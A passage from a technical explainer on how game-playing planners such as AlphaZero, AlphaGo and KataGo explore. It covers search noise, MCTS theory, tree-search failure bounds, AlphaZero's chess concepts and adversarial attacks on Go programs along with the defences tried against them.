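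Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, using a nine-by-nine board. They first trained networks to imitate a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. One network learned only which move the search chose, while another learned the full distribution of the search's visits across moves, as AlphaZero does. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 per cent. But the network trained on the distribution was stronger by about 50 Elo points, because it had learned how serious different mistakes were. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of games.

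The apprentice's guidance of the search had a larger effect. The search directed by the apprentice's policy won 97 per cent of games against the plain search. Evaluating the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56 per cent.

The same paper directly compares expert iteration with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Both methods started from the same imitation-trained network, and neither used a value network. Averaged over five runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster, with speed measured in network evaluations. Anthony and colleagues attribute part of the difference to tree search considering several replies to each move, which keeps its plans from becoming specialised against the current opponent. The experiment measured playing strength, not whether expert iteration found strategies that REINFORCE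 would never have reached, and both methods began with a policy already learned from a search.

A recent result weakens the case that training needs search. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero without human games or any search during training. They report that after five months on seven graphics processors, it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo, the 2016 program that preceded AlphaGo Zero. QZero learns action values from stored games rather than using policy gradients, and includes a term that keeps the policy varied. Its success supports the idea that several kinds of learning may be able to find a game's strategies, although AlphaGo is a lower standard than AlphaZero.

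### Where chance still matters

Because AlphaZero trains on its own searches, a wrong prior can perpetuate itself. A move that the search never tries receives no visits, so its target is zero, and its prior falls further. Silver and colleagues (2017) counter this with random noise. Before each search in training, the program replaces a quarter of the prior at the root:

P′(a) = 0.75 × P(a) + 0.25 × η(a)

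The numbers η(a) are random shares that add up to one. AlphaZero draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, with a setting that depends on the game and makes the shares uneven, so that a few moves get a lot and most get almost nothing. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, the average move gains 0.7 percentage points from this noise, too little to reach the threshold of 1.6 per cent. But because the shares are uneven, a given move with a prior near zero receives enough noise to pass the threshold and get a visit in about one search in seven.

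Anthony and colleagues did not need this noise in Hex. Their selection rule adds the network's policy to an older formula, UCT, in which the exploration bonus does not depend on the prior:

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + b × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here b is a constant. The bonus is infinite for an unvisited move, so the search tries every legal move at the root at least once, however low the probability the network gives it. This uses some simulations on absurd moves. In PUCT, by contrast, the prior multiplies the whole bonus, so a low enough prior keeps a move out of the search.

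AlphaZero adds noise to the network's priors only at the root of the search tree and uses them unchanged deeper in the tree. Suppose that a strategy needs two unlikely moves by the same player. Noise may lead the search to try the first, but the search will then evaluate it mainly by its likely continuations and may reject it without trying the second. To learn the strategy, the program needs either a value network that already rates the position after the first move as promising, or a game in which it plays the first move, so that the second becomes an option at the root of a later search and its prior gets noise too.

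Self-play provides some such games because the program sometimes draws a move at random, in proportion to the visits, instead of playing the most visited one. A move with one visit out of 800 then has one chance in 800 of being played. The 2017 paper mentions no limit to this rule, but the pseudocode applies it only to the first 30 moves of a game, 15 by each side, after which the program always plays the most visited move.

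Trudeau (2023), in a thesis on AlphaZero's exploration, points out that every training game begins at the initial position and varies only over the first few moves, so AlphaZero explores less among the positions deeper in the game. Its values may be inaccurate there, and the search depends on those values. Trudeau's remedy, Go-Exploit, changes where the training games start, which is the same idea as using random starting states in the twenty-step task.

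### Search as a form of policy optimisation

Tree search and policy gradients look like very different methods, but Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that they are closely related. They prove that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve a problem familiar from policy-gradient research: find the probabilities y that maximise

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

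The sum is the expected value of a move drawn from y, with q(a) as the search's average value for each move. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior P. Its weight is

λ = c × √N / (|A| + N)

where |A| is the number of legal moves. With 35 legal moves and 800 simulations, λ is about 0.044. If c is constant, four times as many simulations cut it roughly in half. A short search therefore stays close to the prior, and a long one relies more and more on the values it has found.

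A policy gradient can be understood as one small step towards solving a problem of this kind. AlphaZero differs mainly in that it gets q from a search, so q can cover actions the agent has never taken.

The visit counts only approximate the exact solution, and the gap matters most for unlikely moves. Grill and colleagues prove that if the exact solution stayed the same throughout a search, the two would differ by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), which is about 4 percentage points here. A late discovery changes the exact solution, so the bound no longer applies. In the example with the 2 per cent move, the exact solution at the end of the search gives the move a probability of about 81 per cent, but the move has only 34 per cent of the visits. The evidence from the search already supported the higher figure, but the hundreds of earlier visits to the favourite kept the move's share down.

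Grill and colleagues name this delay as one weakness of visit counts. Another is that the counts improve the target only for moves the search has tried, and some moves need a very large number of simulations before their first visit. In a reduced version of MuZero, they replaced the visit counts with the exact solution and tested it on Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game with at most 18 actions. With five simulations per step, the new version learned faster and reached clearly higher scores. Most of that gain came from using the exact solution as the training target. With about 24 simulations or more, the two versions performed similarly on this game. The problem is therefore most severe when there are fewer simulations than actions, because the search cannot try every action even once.

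### Looking ahead without a tree

MCTS works well when simulations pass through the same positions many times, because its averages and visit counts are then based on many samples. With a vast number of possible actions or much randomness, simulations would visit most positions in the tree only once. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) offers an alternative that stores no tree.

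The program makes a temporary copy of the policy network and uses it to choose the moves in its simulations. Each simulation runs for a limited number of moves, after which the value network evaluates the final position. A policy-gradient update then makes the moves of that simulation more likely if the evaluation was good and less likely if it was bad. Later simulations follow the adjusted policy, so they concentrate on promising lines as they would in a tree search. The program still uses PUCT only for the first move of each simulation, with visit counts for just the current position. To save time, it adjusts only the last part of the network.

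The experiments again used Hex, with six trained networks and 800 simulations per move. A plain Monte Carlo search, whose simulations follow the unadjusted policy, was on average about 200 Elo points stronger than the network without search. Policy Gradient Search added about 65 points, and MCTS was about 20 points stronger than Policy Gradient Search. Most of the benefit therefore came from simulating ahead, and most of the rest from adapting the simulations to earlier results. The tree itself contributed relatively little at this length of search.

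The differences grew when each search was used as the expert in expert iteration, because each small advantage carried over into the next round. Training with MCTS produced the strongest networks, followed by Policy Gradient Search and then plain Monte Carlo search. Even so, the program trained with Policy Gradient Search defeated MoHex 2.0, the strongest open-source Hex program, on the nine-by-nine board without learning from any human games.

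Like ordinary policy-gradient training, Policy Gradient Search can reinforce a line of play only after sampling it. But the value network can supply a reward long before the game ends, and the program can run all its simulations from the current position.

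## What unexpected strategies have game-playing planners found?

A move can surprise expert players even if the program's network was likely to play it, so surprise alone doesn't show that search got past the exploration limit. To do that, search must find a move that the network alone would almost never have played. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is the best-known example of a move that both surprised experts and was unlikely for the network.

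### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world Go titles, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Its search used one network that proposed moves and another that predicted the winner. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on thousands of human expert games before it played against versions of itself, a step left out for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's prior came from a network trained to predict expert moves, so its search started with a similarly low probability for the move. Under AlphaZero's search settings, a move with such a low prior could wait more than a million simulations for its first visit. AlphaGo used different settings, but the low prior still put the move at a severe disadvantage at the start of the search.

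The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo's search must have given the move a very high estimated value, because that value had to outweigh a very low prior. The estimate combined the value network's prediction with the results of fast playouts to the end of the game. The argument is plausible, but the high value is inferred from the program's design rather than taken from its log.

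Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities. After seeing the move, he changed his mind and said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." According to a Google Arts & Culture page on the match, the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and no experienced player would have chosen it.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how rarely people would play a move, not how good the move is. Google gave the same figure for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. Strong human players also sometimes find moves to which a network trained on human games gives a very low probability.

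### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so a move that people rarely play did not necessarily have a low prior probability in its network. The sacrifices that made the program famous may have had quite high priors by the end of training. Its matches against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, are evidence that its way of playing wins.

Silver and colleagues reported a first match in 2017. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer match, in which each program managed its own time over a whole game.

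| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs (Google's neural-network chips) | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, with a draw as half a win | 64% | 57% |

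The 2018 score corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, half the 2017 lead. AlphaZero also won matches that started from common human openings and matches against a newer version of Stockfish. The two programs need different hardware, so the contest could not be exactly equal, but Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second, so AlphaZero did not win by examining more of them.

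The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer*. In DeepMind's 2018 announcement, Sadler describes how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power". He attributes this to a style that keeps AlphaZero's pieces as mobile as possible while restricting the opponent's. The program also seems to give less weight than usual to material, the total value of a player's pieces, and will sacrifice some early for a much later benefit. Sadler thinks traditional engines can drift in positions that have no concrete solution to calculate, and that AlphaZero is at its best in such positions. These judgements come from experts who knew the games well, but DeepMind published them as part of its own publicity.

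### A queen sacrifice, move by move

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a sacrifice of this kind, which appeared as a possible continuation in one of AlphaZero's searches, not in a game it played. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The last column of the table shows White's running total.

| Move | White | Black | White's gain or loss |
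|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6, attacking the bishop | 0 |
| 10 | Bishop retreats to e3 | Castles, moving the king towards the h6 pawn | 0 |
| 11 | Knight takes knight | Pawn takes knight | 0 |
| 12 | Queen takes pawn | Knight to g4, which opens a line from Black's bishop to White's queen | +1 |
| 13 | Pawn takes knight | Bishop takes queen | −5 |
| 14 | Bishop takes bishop | | −2 |

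At move 13, White takes the knight instead of moving the queen to safety. This gives up the queen and leaves White two points of material worse off than at the start. No quick checkmate follows, and White goes on bringing pieces into play. Schut and colleagues still judge White's position better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. Black has also lost the bishop that stood in front of the king.

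White's detour at moves 9 and 10 makes the sacrifice work. If the bishop goes straight to e3, the same exchanges lead to the same total of −2, but Black's pawn is still on h7 and White is losing. The two final positions differ only in where one pawn stands, so counting the pieces cannot distinguish them. A program that looked ahead eleven single moves (six by White and five by Black) and then counted the pieces would reject the sacrifice in both cases. To choose the sacrifice only when it works, a program must either search much further or have a value function that has learned how much such a weakness matters over the rest of a game.

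### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues found this line while looking for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treat a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For a given position they take the line of play that the search preferred and a line from the same tree that it rated clearly lower. They then look for the v with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfies

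v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred line and the rejected one. A vector that passes this test represents something more strongly present along the preferred line, such as active pieces. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the total small sets most entries of v to zero, so the vector is less likely to mix several ideas.

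Schut and colleagues searched for concepts using only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. To check whether each concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of the network on examples of it and tested that version on new examples. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

To test for novelty, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and computed the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from the human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

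A concept that passes the novelty test is poorly represented in a sample of human games, but human players may still know it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn move with a bishop is an old idea. The possibly new element in their example is the queen sacrifice that the provocation prepares.

Four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them and attempted a new set based on the same concepts. Their scores, which the paper lists without names, rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each set had 12 or 16 puzzles, so the gains ranged from one puzzle to five. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its calculations and in 24 of 52 afterwards.

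The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. No comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so part of the gain could have come from practice at guessing AlphaZero's moves or from an easier second set of positions. The scoring also treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer, though the grandmasters sometimes disagreed with it. In one endgame, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced a draw. A grandmaster called it the worst of the drawing moves in practice because it gave the opponent no chance to go wrong. AlphaZero trained against an opponent as strong as itself, so its training did little to reward moves that only a weaker player would answer badly.

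AlphaZero's solution to one of the puzzles is an unexpected, quiet plan. White's pieces are active on the right-hand side of the board, where most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. The grandmaster who received the puzzle chose that capture and thought it led to equality. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row (Qc1) so that it can return on the other side. In its main line, neither side captures anything until White's seventh move. Schut and colleagues consider this plan the only way to keep an advantage, since White cannot break through on the right. They suspect that people who are already attacking on one side tend to carry on there, whereas AlphaZero changes plan more readily.

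### How much of it was already known?

Much of what AlphaZero learned is ordinary chess knowledge. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched the network for human concepts such as king safety and threats to the queen. They tested the components of Stockfish's evaluation and 116 concepts they had programmed themselves. For each concept, they fitted a linear formula to predict it from the activations of a single layer.

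They scored the predictions for graded concepts with r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. From 64,000 training steps onwards, r² for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position was above 0.75 after ten layers of the network. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to predict. A good prediction shows that the information is present in the network, but not that AlphaZero uses it. The method also finds only concepts that someone has already defined, so it cannot detect the kind of idea Schut and colleagues were looking for.

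Training in this study lasted a million steps, and the network gained most of its basic knowledge early. It learned the value of the pieces between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Mobility and king safety began to affect its evaluations at around 32,000 steps, and the standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000. The network then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps.

Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero. The version trained for 64,000 steps made long-term sacrifices whose danger the 32,000-step version underestimated. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted the same kind of sacrifice, defended well and won with its extra material. Some of the early sacrifices therefore succeeded only because the opponent was weak. An unusual strategy that wins in self-play may be a mistake that the opponent has not yet learned to punish.

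AlphaZero also rediscovered the Berlin Defence, a reply to the Ruy Lopez that chess players long thought slightly inferior. It became fashionable after Kramnik championed it at the top level. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero's network ended with about 90 per cent of its prior probability on the Berlin Defence. In the other two, it put almost as much on the traditional reply. McGrath and colleagues see little theoretical difference between the two moves, so chance may have decided which one each run settled on.

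### Finding a strategy and playing it again

DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Much of its strength came from searching during play. DeepMind rated it at 5,185 Elo points with search and 3,055 when the network chose moves alone. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

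In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero, with and without its search, and their own 270-million-parameter transformer, which never searches during play. The transformer predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
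|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Searchless transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

A search of 400 simulations raised the rating of AlphaZero's policy network by almost 700 points. Yet the transformer, without searching, solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It cannot have memorised its moves, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data. A program can evidently play many deep combinations without searching for them.

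But the transformer did not discover those combinations itself. Ruoss and colleagues trained it on 15.3 billion evaluations by Stockfish 16, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days to compute. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper on another chess network, describes their work as distilling a search-based algorithm. The distillation was incomplete, as the transformer finished more than 400 points below Stockfish.

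A network may also look ahead without a search program. McGrath and colleagues could predict from the activations of AlphaZero's network whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. They conclude that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead within its layers.

In Schut and colleagues' teaching test, copying a strategy took much less training than finding it would have. After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples, an earlier version of AlphaZero's network reached a level on one concept that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. The examples included the moves AlphaZero had chosen, so the earlier version did not have to explore.

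AlphaGo's move 37 is the clearest of these finds in which search changed the choice during play. A program that sampled its moves from the human-trained network would have played it about once in 10,000 visits to that position. But the search relied on a value network that had already learned from self-play which positions tend to win, so part of the discovery came from training. The contributions of search and training are harder to separate in AlphaZero, because its network learned from its own searches throughout training. Liu and Wang's QZero became strong at Go without any search in training, but its rating is not evidence that it would choose a move like move 37.

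## When does tree search miss a winning strategy?

Tree search has its own exploration limit. It chooses where to look next based on the values it has found so far, so it can neglect a winning strategy for a long time if the early steps all look slightly worse than the alternatives. Theorists have built small artificial trees in which finding that strategy would take longer than any computer could run. Attacks on Go programs have since shown that a superhuman program can overlook a danger that an amateur would see, even when it has the exact rules and searches deeply.

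### A chain of tempting exits

Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed the standard example, the D-chain, in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*. A single player makes up to D decisions in a row, choosing each time to continue or exit. With D = 20, the first exit gives a reward of 0.95, the next 0.90, and so on down to 0 for the last. A player who continues all twenty times receives 1, the best reward in the tree.

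UCT and AlphaZero's rule both value an option by the average result of the simulations that took it. Until a simulation reaches the far end, every simulation that continues past the first exit ends at a later one and gets a reward of at most 0.90. Continuing therefore looks at least 0.05 worse than taking the first exit, and only the exploration bonus makes the search try it again. The same thing happens at each later decision, which few simulations reach.

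Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, work out how much search is needed under AlphaZero's rule. They give both options a prior of 50 per cent, so an option with n visits at a decision with N visits has a bonus of c × √N / (1 + n). If c is 2, the bonus can make up the difference of 0.05 only while n is below about 40√N. Out of a million simulations, at most 40,000 continue past the first decision and at most 8,000 past the second. Continuing also never gets more visits than exiting, so the number of simulations that continue at least halves at every decision, and none goes much beyond the fifteenth.

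The calculation can also run backwards from the reward. If m_d is the number of simulations that have continued at least d times, the search can reach the end only if

m_(d−1) ≥ (m_d / cD)²

The last decision needs 2 visits, the one before it 4, then 8, and so on up to 4,096 at the decision that follows eight continuations. From there the squaring takes over. The next five decisions back towards the start need at least about 10,500, 69,000, 3 million, 5 billion and 2 × 10¹⁶ visits, and three more squarings remain. Orseau and Munos summarise the growth in a lower bound on T, the total number of simulations:

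T ≥ 2^(2^k), where k = D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down

For D = 20 and c = 2, k is 8 and T is at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Checking every endpoint of a full binary tree of this depth would take about a million visits.

UCT does even worse because its bonus grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, so it returns to a neglected option even more rarely. The lower bound is a tower of exponentials (e raised to a power that itself contains e raised to a power, and so on) that gets taller as D grows. At D = 20 the tower has four levels, and two of them already give a number with more than 100 trillion digits.

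Coquelin and Munos published bounds for UCT and for a variant with a larger bonus. Orseau and Munos later corrected an oversight in those proofs and added the result for AlphaZero's rule. The correction matters at moderate depths. For the variant with D = 25, the corrected lower bound is only 65,536 simulations, fewer than the 34 million endpoints of the full tree, although the bound still grows double exponentially with depth. Orseau and Munos print much larger figures for their worked examples, but these match the formulas only if the logarithms are natural rather than base 2.

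### When the bounds do not apply

The search wastes simulations on the D-chain by taking the same exits repeatedly. Orseau and Munos point out that an algorithm could avoid this if every exit ended the game, because it could mark each finished branch and never enter it again. With D = 20, it would run out of exits after 20 simulations and find the reward on the 21st. They rule this out by making the tree continue forever behind each exit, so no branch is ever finished. Games of chess and Go do end, but a search can seldom exhaust every continuation of a middle-game position, so marking finished branches helps mainly near the end of a game.

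A well-trained network could also let the search reach the end of the chain quickly, either because the prior strongly favours continuing or because the value network rates the later states close to 1. The bounds apply to a search whose network has learned nothing useful about the strategy.

Making the search more varied does not reliably solve this problem. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) analyses MENTS, a tree search with an entropy bonus, on a D-chain joined to a region with many possible paths but no reward. If the bonus is large, MENTS recommends the region without reward, because it can vary its choices most there. If the bonus is small, MENTS needs an exponential number of simulations to reach the end of the chain.

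### Searching by probability instead of reward

Levin tree search uses only a policy and ignores intermediate rewards, so they cannot mislead it. It visits states in increasing order of depth divided by the probability the policy gives the path to them, and it reaches a state at depth d with path probability π within 1 + d/π visits. If the policy gives the right action a 90 per cent chance at each of twenty steps, the search needs at most about 165 visits. At 50 per cent per step the limit is about 21 million, which an ordinary computer can manage. The guarantee still depends on coverage, because π is also the probability that the policy would complete the path by chance.

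*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) adds a way to use signs of progress, called clues, such as a useful lemma in a proof or a solved part of a puzzle. Its algorithm, √LTS, in effect starts a new Levin search from every state it visits. A function called the rerooter gives each state a weight, and the algorithm divides its effort among the searches in proportion to those weights.

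For any division of the solution path into subtasks, they prove that

T ≤ max over subtasks i of [ (W / wᵢ) × costᵢ ]

Here costᵢ bounds the visits that a Levin search needs to complete subtask i from its starting state, wᵢ is the weight of that state, and W is the total weight the rerooter has assigned. Unlike in a single search from the start, the bounds for the subtasks do not multiply.

In the branching version of the twenty-step task, a uniform policy leaves more than a trillion final states to check. Suppose the right path has one clue at step ten, and the rerooter gives equal weight to the clue and the starting state and none to other states. √LTS is then guaranteed to find the solution within about 2.8 million visits. If another 999 states at step ten have misleading clues, this bound rises to about 1.4 billion, still roughly a thousand times fewer than without clues. With suitable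 weights, √LTS is at most a logarithmic factor worse than plain Levin search.

These results are theorems, and Orseau and colleagues leave learning a good rerooter to later work. The method also looks for a single path to a solution, whereas a player in a two-person game needs a response to every move the opponent might make.

### Shallow traps in chess

A search against an opponent can also go wrong when a move works well against nearly every reply but loses to one. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, call the resulting position a trap if the opponent has a fairly simple winning strategy from it. In a soft trap, the opponent can force a significant advantage, such as winning a rook, within a few moves.

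One study of 50 grandmaster games compared a minimax search that looked eight single moves ahead with one that looked only two ahead. In 52 per cent of the games, the two searches gave significantly different values for the best move at least once. The researchers count each such difference as a soft trap. In one position Black is in check, and the shallow search selects moving the king to the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps a rook, and Black has to give up at least a queen and a rook for White's queen. Black could have prevented this with a simple pawn move.

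Traps are particularly dangerous for methods that sample and average. Ramanujan and colleagues first tested UCT against minimax in chess, giving neither method any chess knowledge. UCT scored 94 and 96 per cent against minimax searches of four and six levels, respectively. They then gave both methods the evaluation function from GNU Chess. Even with 50,000 simulations per move, UCT was now only about as strong as a two-level minimax search. Minimax checks every reply, so it cannot miss a refutation within its search depth.

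At the time, UCT had already produced master-level programs for Go on a nine-by-nine board, but it did poorly in chess even with a good evaluation function. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore attribute the difference mainly to the structure of the two games and to how each defines winning. A chess game can end suddenly in checkmate, whereas the winner in Go is the player who controls more of the board at the end, so a local mistake often loses only part of the board. This suggests that shallow traps are rarer in Go, though the evidence is UCT's success there rather than a count of traps in both games.

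Averaging also delays recovery after the search has found the refutation. Suppose a move has averaged 0.60 over 1,000 simulations when the search discovers a reply that wins for the opponent every time. The average drops to 0.50 only after another 200 lost simulations. In artificial game trees with a few critical moves, Ramanujan and colleagues found that the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of those moves. AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength in chess with a search that also averages, so a trained network can evidently steer sampling past most of the game's traps, but only if its training has prepared it for them.

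### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns from self-play, much like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used its own network on its turns and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore searched for moves that worked against KataGo, even if a better player would have punished them.

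The adversary also had an exploration problem, because it started with a random network and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo that did not search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The adversary's first successful strategy made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They repeated the training, using about 14 per cent as much computation as had gone into KataGo, and it produced a different strategy, the cyclic attack.

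In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The cyclic attack leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

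More search helped KataGo against the cyclic adversary, but very little for the computation added. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97 per cent against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. It won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million simulations per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

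The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the attack from its game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, including one where the program started with nine extra stones, normally a decisive advantage. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other people have since used the attack against several more Go programs.

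### Why perfect rules were not enough

Most of KataGo's simulations end with the network's evaluation of an unfinished game. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe at the end of every line, more simulations repeat the mistake until the capture is within the search's reach. The policy prior can make this worse by directing the search away from the moves that would save the ring. KataGo's search applied the rules of Go exactly, so the error did not come from a faulty model of the game, as it can in planners that learn their model.

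The training history suggests that the network misjudged rings because self-play alone had not produced enough of them. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move, so the network could evidently learn to handle these positions once it trained on enough of them. Ordinary self-play had probably produced too few because an opponent that misjudged rings in the same way would not favour moves that built the attack.

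The adversary won most often with between 128 and 600 simulations per move, and more did not help, so its success did not depend on deep lookahead either. It had already learned the strategy by training against KataGo, using search as it did so, and could then carry it out with a relatively short search.

### How far the defences helped

The protection against the original adversary did not last. After further training against the defended program, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three kinds of defence and trained new adversaries against each.

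They first examined later KataGo networks, which had trained for longer on positions from the attack. Next, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Lastly, they replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They wanted to know whether convolution prevented the program from recognising a large ring.

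The table gives the results of cyclic attacks. The figure of 27 per cent comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
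| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences in the table removed the weakness. The table can't be used to rank them, because the adversaries differ from program to program and had different amounts of training. The transformer's result also rules out convolution as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause.

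The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo with search usually beat every earlier adversary. A new adversary was then trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. More search was an effective defence against this adversary, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations per move.

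Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. One adversary led the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations per move but became less effective with more search.

The networks did not generalise from one cyclic attack to the next, though the attacks look much alike to people and the defence is easy to explain to a novice. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the project, KataGo's developer argues that the number of different ring fights is combinatorially large, since the size of the ring and the stones inside it can vary in many ways. Training on one version may therefore not prepare a network for many others.

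Combining convolutional and transformer layers has given a more encouraging result. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two kinds of layer and trained the network on a million games between strong human players. In games started from 24 positions that already had a ring on the board, the original cyclic adversary won 24 per cent against the mixed network and 70 per cent against a purely convolutional one. However, the researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the earlier defences had also looked good until new adversaries were trained against them.

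The mixed network was also better at judging ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board in a long zigzag of nearly forced moves. Human players find ladders fairly easy, but programs like AlphaZero have had persistent trouble with them. Ju and colleagues trained a small additional output to predict whether the chased group would escape. Its accuracy was 80 per cent with the mixed network and 59 per cent with the convolutional one.

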